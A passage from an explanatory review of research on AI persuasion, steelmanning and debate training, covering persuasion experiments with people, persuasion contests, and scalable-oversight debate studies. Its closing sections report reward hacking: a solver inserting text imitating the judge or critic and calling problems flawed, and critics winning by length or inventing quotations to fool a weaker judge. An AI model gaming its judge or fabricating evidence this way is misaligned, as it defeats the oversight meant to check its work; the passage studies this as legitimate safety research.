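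This result deserves less weight for several reasons. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse less, then trained it on conspiracy websites because it still didn't follow their instruction to persuade. They measured the gain from imitation against that model, so the gain may partly reflect a model of conspiracy blogs learning to write a normal argument. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even with instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects in Hackenburg's experiments. The pairs used in the last stage of training also came from the same collection as the examples for imitation, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Finally, the researchers didn't preregister the study.

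The two results may still be compatible. Hackenburg's larger Llama was already almost as persuasive as GPT-4o, the main source of its examples, whereas Dalmiere's model started out much less persuasive than its examples. Imitation probably helps most when the examples are much better than what the model would have written. Training a weak model on steelmen written by skilled advocates or a much stronger model could therefore increase its persuasiveness by more than 0.26 points.

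Neither team used reinforcement learning with persuasion as the reward. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes using it to train a 3-billion-weight Llama model to change the beliefs of another language model. The Llama model became significantly more persuasive, even towards two models from other families that were not used in its training, but it remained less persuasive than the best large models. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning produces a general skill, but the experiment did not test the model on people.

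### Two versions of GPT-4o

The third experiment in Hackenburg's study included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that the researchers had not trained to persuade. The versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. Across all conditions, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. About 76% of its claims were accurate, compared with 89% for the older version, a drop of 12.5 points.

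That gap in persuasion is larger than the 2.3 points the reward model added to the Llama models, and slightly larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers predicted from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what caused the difference. If users or graders preferred answers with more facts, training on their preferences could have produced a model that made more claims, persuaded more people and made more errors, even if no one was trying to make it persuasive. But other changes could have had the same effect, and the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company. It does show that a developer's ordinary post-training can change persuasive capability substantially.

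### Facts, stories and moral appeals

To find out what made some conversations more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Seven described a strategy, and the eighth told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. They also measured each conversation's information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

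The effects below are averages over all three experiments, relative to the plain instruction, and the numbers of claims come from the third.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the plain instruction | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mix: choose freely among all the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate: combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
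| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling: tell a personal story | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Plain: be as persuasive as you can | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the participant's own values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the participant's view, then argue | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The instruction that made models most persuasive was also the one most like a request for a steelman. The model was asked to lead with the most compelling evidence, answer common misconceptions and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. This is evidence that steelmanning and persuasion overlap as skills, since a model that gets better at assembling evidence for a view also gets better at what persuaded people most in these experiments.

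Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Both require the model to find out what the participant thinks or values, which takes up turns it could have used to present evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these methods may work better for human persuaders, for instance if people find an AI's empathy less convincing. The storytelling instruction put the model at a disadvantage because it asked for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, and the model had to invent that person.

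Across the eight instructions, persuasion was 0.30 points higher for each extra claim. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, though with only eight instructions its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the study.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction changes much more than the number of claims, so 0.30 points is not the effect of adding one fact to an argument. In the third experiment, the norms instruction produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the plain instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have made it 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Even without the information instruction, Grok-3 made about 10 more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o but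 was only half a point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance.

Information density also explains little of the reward model's effect. Using it to choose replies added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Most of the gain must have come from other qualities of the chosen replies, perhaps better-chosen evidence or a more suitable tone.

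The advantage of the information instruction also seems to depend on the model. Developers have since replaced the commercial models in Hackenburg's study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction on newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two experiments with 19,145 people, it made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and OpenAI's models less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised support for its position by 17 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade and by 13 with the information instruction. Claude Sonnet 4, the most persuasive of the four models in that experiment, gained less than one point from the information instruction. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts when told to persuade, so the instruction adds little, but that wouldn't explain why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

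Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving the models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning the models on personalised conversations, and training the reward model with details such as age, party and ideology. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

This weakens one reason for thinking that steelman training wouldn't make a model more persuasive, which is that the best arguments for a view may not suit the audience. If tailoring adds less than half a point, a good general case may be nearly as persuasive as one written for a particular reader. However, the comparison understates how much tailoring helps, because even the models without personal details could respond to what participants said during the conversation, which the author of a single essay can't do.

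### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate.

Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. It was lower with the reward model, and lower in the newer version of GPT-4o than in the older one. The information instruction also reduced accuracy, cutting the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 was among the most persuasive models, but in the second experiment its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

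Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. Among the open models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, with 1.8 more points of persuasion and 5 more percentage points of accuracy for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. More capable models presumably have more accurate facts to draw on, while the information instruction calls for more facts without adding to what the model has learned. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by the UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, similarly suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of accurate facts and start using weaker ones.

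If that is correct, the false claims are a by-product and may not add to the persuasion. The researchers tested this by telling the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. This produced 0.7 points less persuasion than the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance.

But it was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. At about nine claims per conversation, which was typical for the information instruction in that experiment, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. Permission to lie doesn't seem to have helped this model, but we can't conclude much from this about how persuasive a skilful liar would be.

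When the researchers compared all the conditions in the study, holding the total number of claims constant, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less so. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only about 0.01 more. However, in a later contest with human experts, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Both comparisons are correlational, and the models in conditions with many errors may also have argued badly in other ways.

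Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant facing the most persuasive combination would have read roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1 in the average conversation.

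## Whether understanding the other side makes a better persuader

In Hackenburg's experiments, models persuaded people best when told to supply facts, which a model can do without understanding how its listener thinks. This is some evidence against the intuitive argument that steelmanning and persuasion are linked because both depend on understanding the other side.

"The other side" also means something different in the two tasks. Steelmanning rent control requires understanding its supporters, but persuading a particular landlord to vote for it requires understanding that landlord. Training on both sides of many issues should teach a model what supporters and opponents tend to find convincing, but it doesn't give the model practice at finding out what a particular person thinks.

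### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with people who persuade well or do it for a living. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

The first three experiments measured changes of opinion much as Hackenburg's earlier ones had, on the same 100-point scale, but used only ten positions on UK policy. A website randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them were told to give facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier study.

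| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Four days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

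The selected laypeople were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue for. The best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

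AI was more persuasive than all four human groups, and its lead over the debaters was 3.1 to 6.1 points (95% confidence interval). Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

### Debating as a parallel to steelman training

Of these groups, the debaters had the training most like steelmanning. Competitive debaters get their side from the organisers, often only minutes before a debate, so over the years they argue for many positions they reject and learn to expect the best replies. The debaters in this study had competed for nearly nine years on average. If such practice made people much better at changing minds, the debaters should have clearly outperformed the selected laypeople and the canvassers.

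They did only slightly better, by 1.1 and 1.4 points, and the confidence intervals for the three groups overlap heavily. Even this small advantage may have nothing to do with arguing both sides. The debaters had chosen the policies and done paid research on them, and people who are already persuasive are probably more likely to take up debating and reach a final. The canvassers took part in a later experiment and had no practice conversations on the platform. But debating may also teach habits that impress judges and put other people off, which would hide a benefit from understanding both sides. A causal test would randomly assign people to practise arguing one side or both for the same number of hours, then measure how far they moved strangers' opinions.

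The persuaders' methods are more direct evidence about understanding the listener. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. Individual talent didn't seem to matter much either, since the standard deviation between persuaders within a group was only about 0.7 points. The highest individual estimate, for a debater after coaching, was 9.9 points, which is 4 points below the AI average in the first two experiments.

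### Slowing the AI down and coaching the debaters

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, adjusting the requested word count daily to keep the average on target. This made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive and eliminated its lead over the debaters, who had by then received coaching. The estimated difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

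The AI lost its lead when its messages were short, which suggests that the lead did not come from a better understanding of its listeners. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They also felt less understood, so part of the impression that an AI understands people may come from how much it writes.

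Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is strong evidence that quantity matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the limit changed speed, length and claims together. The debaters also seem to have persuaded more per claim. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five, yet they tied with an AI making 12. Perhaps they chose points that suited the listener better, which would fit the idea that understanding helps, or perhaps they relied more on moral arguments, which a count of checkable facts would miss.

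After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between humans and AI, whether they included the slowed-down AI (1.4 points in the humans' favour) or left it out (0.9 points in the AI's favour).

The 43 debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They wrote longer messages afterwards but gained only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The coaching mostly showed them how the AI argued, so the result is little evidence of whether understanding their listeners better would have helped.

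In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children more than 18 canvassers did, despite their long experience with donors. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers.

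These effects largely faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### A game that rewards understanding

Ordinary persuasion experiments can't show whether a model understands its listener, because a model may succeed with good general arguments. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game in which general arguments should fail. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe and want.)

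The persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener is missing four of them and starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Learning two particular facts would lead the listener to prefer the persuader's proposal, but learning everything would lead them to prefer the third. The persuader therefore has to find out what this listener knows and values, then reveal the right facts and withhold others. Revealing facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games.

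At first the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal given the information it had. When persuaders could see the program's information and values, OpenAI's o3 won 65% of games and human persuaders won 22%. When they had to ask about these, o3 won 6% and the humans won 29%. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

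Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people. When the persuader could not see what the listeners knew and valued, o3 now won 51% of games against people role-playing assigned values, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Against people acting on their own values, o3 won 43% and human persuaders 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On average, o3 asked less than one question per game. If the program had heard the same facts as the role-players, o3 would have won 2% of those games, so it must have persuaded people in a way that would not have worked on the program.

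The human games were few, with between 18 and 62 per condition after Moore and colleagues discarded more than half, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their values. The program was also harder to persuade than people were. When two proposals were equally good, it kept its first choice, whereas people could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People also sometimes said what they wanted without being asked. Models newer than o3 (April 2025) may ask better questions. Even so, the results show that a model can be very bad at finding out what a listener thinks and still persuade people about as well as human persuaders do.

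The results also suggest that o3 uses such information well when someone else supplies it. It won 94% of the games in which it was shown people's own values, but there were only 18 of these, and its improvement over games where the values were hidden depended on which games the researchers excluded.

### Training a model to expect objections

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, tried to give a model the understanding that o3 seemed to lack. They trained two small models, each with 3 billion weights, to persuade another language model. Each turn went as follows:

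1. The persuader lists three counterclaims to the position it is defending. For a rent cap, one might be that caps discourage building.
2. A separate classifier reads the conversation and predicts, on a five-point scale, how far the listener agrees with each counterclaim.
3. The persuader receives the counterclaims and predictions, reasons about them and writes its next argument.
4. The listener replies, then rates its agreement with the position and with the opposite position, each from 0 to 4.
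5. Reinforcement learning rewards the persuader according to how far the listener's agreement has moved.

The two ratings give a single agreement score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the position − rating of its opposite) / 8

Asking about both prevents a listener that agrees with everything from counting as persuaded. When the score rises, the reward is the increase divided by the largest increase possible, (S_after − S_before) / (1 − S_before). Moving a listener from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a third, while moving one from 0.5 to 0.75 earns a half, so the same increase earns a larger reward when the listener starts out more convinced.

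These were the average shifts in agreement on a 100-point scale, across three listener models and three collections of topics:

| Persuader | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.8 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 12.7 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

ToMAP improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.9 and 2.6 points. Its Qwen version slightly outperformed DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and scored 17.0. Imitating successful conversations helped very little, as in Hackenburg's study.

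The most relevant result for steelmanning comes from a version of ToMAP without the classifier. Against the listener used in training, the Qwen model shifted agreement by 14.7 points with ordinary reinforcement learning, 19.2 with the full method and only 11.9 when it had the list of counterclaims but no predictions. Knowing the objections in general therefore didn't help, and may have hurt. The gain appeared when the model also had an estimate of which objections this listener accepted. Steelman training gives a model plenty of practice at stating the best objections to a view, but none at tracking which of them a particular reader believes. (The comparison covers one persuader and one listener, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of it.)

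ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped making progress after about three turns, and by the tenth turn ToMAP was 10.6 points ahead. Compared with the original Qwen model, ToMAP more often looked for common ground, conceded points and answered objections before the listener raised them.

Every listener was simulated, so these gains are limited evidence about persuading people. The benefit was uneven even among language models. The Qwen version of ToMAP did 1.6 points worse than ordinary reinforcement learning against a Llama listener that wasn't used in its training. Han and colleagues asked people to read 100 of the conversations and judge the listener's final opinion, and their judgements matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This suggests that the ratings fit what the listener wrote, but it doesn't show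 that a person would have found the same arguments convincing.

### How much a persuader gains from knowing the listener

Cheng and You based their approach in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a persuader chooses what information a rational listener receives. The theory shows why knowing the listener can help the persuader.

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 30% chance that a rent cap would work, and will vote for it if that chance reaches 50%. A campaigner can commission a study but must publish the result. A perfectly accurate study would favour the cap, and so win her vote, 30% of the time. The campaigner could instead choose a lenient study that favours every cap that would work and three in seven of those that wouldn't. This study favours the cap with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. After a favourable result,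 the chance that the cap would work is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, which is just enough to win her vote. The campaigner has doubled the chance of a yes, even though the tenant knows exactly how lenient the study is. But choosing the right degree of leniency requires knowing both what she believes now and what it would take to change her vote.

The gains in Cheng and You's experiments were smaller than this example might suggest. Over three rounds with the listener used in training, reinforcement learning raised their small Llama model's average effect from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1's average effect was 1.27 points without this training. With a Qwen listener not used in training, the Llama model's effect rose only from 0.80 to about 0.87. Cheng and You also classified the persuaders' strategies and found that both small and large models relied mainly on information, such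 as evidence for a claim and its likely impact.

### Stating and answering the opposing case

Psychologists have for decades studied a simpler version of the question in people, whether a message persuades more if it mentions the arguments against it. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages, involving 20,111 people. The average effect of including the other side was a correlation of −0.002, or practically nothing. However, the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a similar new study would fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so mentioning the other side could noticeably help or hurt in a particular case.

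An earlier meta-analysis by O'Keefe gives one reason for the spread. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answered the opposing arguments, but less persuasive when they only mentioned them. The audience's education and initial opinion seemed to make little difference, although *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* describes an experiment in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people who firmly believed the misinformation.

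Knowledge of the opposing case can therefore make a message more or less persuasive, depending on how the writer uses it. If a chatbot sets out the best case for and against a rent cap without answering either, its response resembles the kind of message that persuades less. If a user asks for a speech in favour of the cap, the same chatbot can draw on the opposing case to answer the strongest objections.

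Rapoport expected that accurately restating an opponent's view would be beneficial by itself. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested this with short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, distorted it or went straight to the argument for the other charity. Among 200 readers, accurate restatement raised persuasion by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale compared with no restatement, which was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, it raised trust in the speaker by 0.04 points, while distortion lowered trust by 0.35.

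This is weak evidence against Rapoport, who was concerned with the effect on the opponent. Younis's readers were onlookers whose own views had not been restated. The speaker also restated arguments without answering them, which O'Keefe's results suggest is less persuasive than restating and answering them.

Adding evidence increased persuasion more reliably. Across 31 comparisons in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, messages with more evidence were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.225 and a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. Of the 30 design choices they examined, this was one of only two for which the interval excluded zero. The AI's success with large numbers of claims fits a pattern researchers had already found in messages written by people.

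### Which part of the skill the two tasks share

ToMAP and the contest with human experts may conflict less than they seem to. ToMAP's persuaders were small models that easily ran out of new points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, up to 12% of the Qwen model's eight-word sequences repeated its previous turn. Considering counterclaims gave it new points to make, so some of ToMAP's gain may have come from more varied material. A large model that already makes 37 claims in a conversation needs that variety much less.

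People also make a persuader's job easier than the program in Moore's game did. A tenant who worries that a rent cap will stop landlords from doing repairs will probably say so, and a model can answer her without having guessed her view first. In that setting, knowing good answers to common objections matters more than being able to guess which one she has.

If steelmanning and persuasion share a skill, it is more likely to be knowing the arguments well than understanding a particular person. Steelman training could therefore still make a model more persuasive, but how much will depend on how well the model could already find good evidence and answer objections.

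To test whether steelman training improves a model's arguments or only adds more of them, a developer could compare a steelman-trained model with an otherwise similar one while holding message length and the number of claims constant. If the steelman-trained model persuaded more people only without these limits, the extra material would be the likely cause. If it still persuaded more people with the limits in place, it would probably be choosing better arguments.

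## What models learn when they are trained to win debates

A developer could also teach a model to choose better arguments by giving it an opponent. In debate training, two copies of a model argue before a weaker judge, and the copy that convinces the judge earns the higher reward. Researchers developed the method to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't easily check, not to teach steelmanning. But it gives a model a lot of practice at arguing a case, and several teams have studied what the model learns from it.

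### Why honesty might win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They argued that a person who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to judge a dispute between two experts about it. In their example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of any of this, but can judge each point once a model has raised it.

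The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how this could be true. Suppose one model gives a false count of the primes below a billion, and must also say how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first model then has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, the two are arguing about a single number, and the judge can settle the debate by checking whether it is prime, without counting the primes.

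Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They offer the result as an analogy, since neither people nor language models behave like the players in the proof. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) distinguishes certifying a correct answer from teaching a model to produce one, and argues that debate research should concentrate on the teaching.

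If the judge sides with one model with probability *p*, that model's expected reward is *p* and its opponent's is 1 − *p*, regardless of which is right. Debate is supposed to encourage honesty because a model gains by exposing its opponent's lies. Under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", Irving and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whoever scores it. They considered rewarding both models for being honest, but without an independent definition of honesty, the two could earn that reward by telling the same lie.

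In the debate proposal, each model chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In steelmanning, the user picks the side, so the model may have to defend a falsehood. The first debate experiments with language models also assigned sides, so they are a better guide to steelman training than the theory is.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

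In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a science-fiction story and a difficult question about it with two possible answers. One model argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, over three rounds of up to 150 words each. The judge couldn't see the story, but the models could quote from it. A tool marked the quotations that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only those.

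The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. Judges chose the right answer this often:

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were without training them. Each model wrote several versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge, much as Hackenburg's reward model picked replies. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Selection helped the model with the right answer more in debates, but helped models with the wrong answer more in consultancy. Khan and colleagues suggest that post-training had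 already made the models good at arguing for true answers and poor at arguing for false ones, which left more room to improve the false arguments.

This result depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell.

### Training a model to debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models on the same kind of task. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it debate against itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and scored it by the judge's final confidence in that side. Training made the higher-scoring speech more probable.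 Other copies were trained in the same way to act as consultants, who argue without an opponent. This consultancy training is close to training a model to steelman using graders' choices.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but first had to fine-tune it on human judgements. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

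Training made the models better at winning in both settings. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge voted for the consultants about half the time, up from 36%. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions by 4 percentage points, but training the consultants did not.

The two groups learned different ways of arguing. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' methods worked on another judge too. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the original judge correlated at 0.98 with win rates when the judge was GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. For consultants the correlation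 was only 0.51, so they had probably learned, in part, to exploit quirks of the original judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried two formats between consultancy and debate. These were the judge's accuracies, averaged over the stages of training:

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant argues for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants argue for opposite answers, and the judge scores each separately | 72% |
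| The judge reads the two consultants' cases together | 75% |
| Debate, in which each model can answer the other | 77% |

Showing the judge both cases, even though neither answered the other, accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap in accuracy between consultancy and debate. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-round debates. Reading both consultants' cases is much like reading a chatbot's best case for and best case against a rent cap. If the result applies to people, a user who reads both steelmen may get most of the protection of a debate, at least on questions with a right answer.

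### Google DeepMind's experiment

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial way to make the judge weaker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports an experiment in which the judge saw everything but was a less capable model. The experiment used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

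One model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles:

1. The solver writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, ending with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Training never changes this judge.
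4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes are for the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using its attempts at both roles.

The solver could give any answer, as Irving and colleagues had wanted. In practice, though, the critic had to argue against every solution, correct or not, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one.

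Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results. They compared debate with two ways of training the solver alone. One used the same judge, and the other used verified answers to show roughly the best that a judge could achieve.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, verified answers | 77.3% |

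Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and verified answers. The gain is only 2.1 points, based on a comparison of four debate runs with three runs of the solver alone. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate how certain the gain is, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference after accuracy peaked matters more. When the solver trained alone, the judge kept approving more of its solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. In real use, a developer without the answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

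The lone solver used crude tricks, such as inserting passages that imitated the judge or a critic commenting on the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't develop the same tricks, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

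A preliminary test by Kenton and colleagues is more worrying for steelman training. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked for the better one, hoping that comparison would make the judge harder to fool. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. A grader choosing the stronger of two cases for rent control has even less to check them against.

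The other result is that a solver trained to satisfy the judge earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on its training problems, while a solver trained on verified answers did much worse on new ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. The same may be true of argument, since a confident tone works equally well in debates about rent control and gun laws, while the best evidence on one is no help with the other.

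### Winning by length

In the team's first attempts at debate, the critic won by writing much longer critiques. The judge favoured length, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A solver gets little useful information from its reward if it loses whatever it writes.

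The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and applied a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length before writing. Training was stable under all three limits, and accuracy was similar. Khan and colleagues had imposed word limits because their model judges also favoured longer arguments.

A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic held to the 150-word limit may leave it out and attack something easier. The judge may then approve a flawed solution. Kenton and colleagues regard the limit as a stopgap, but think debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them in some way.

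The training didn't make the critic honest, either. Early on, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. With 150 words to fill, it began using bold type and emphatic language.

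The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to under 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of debates with the normal judge, but the replies became full of capital letters and accusations against the critic.

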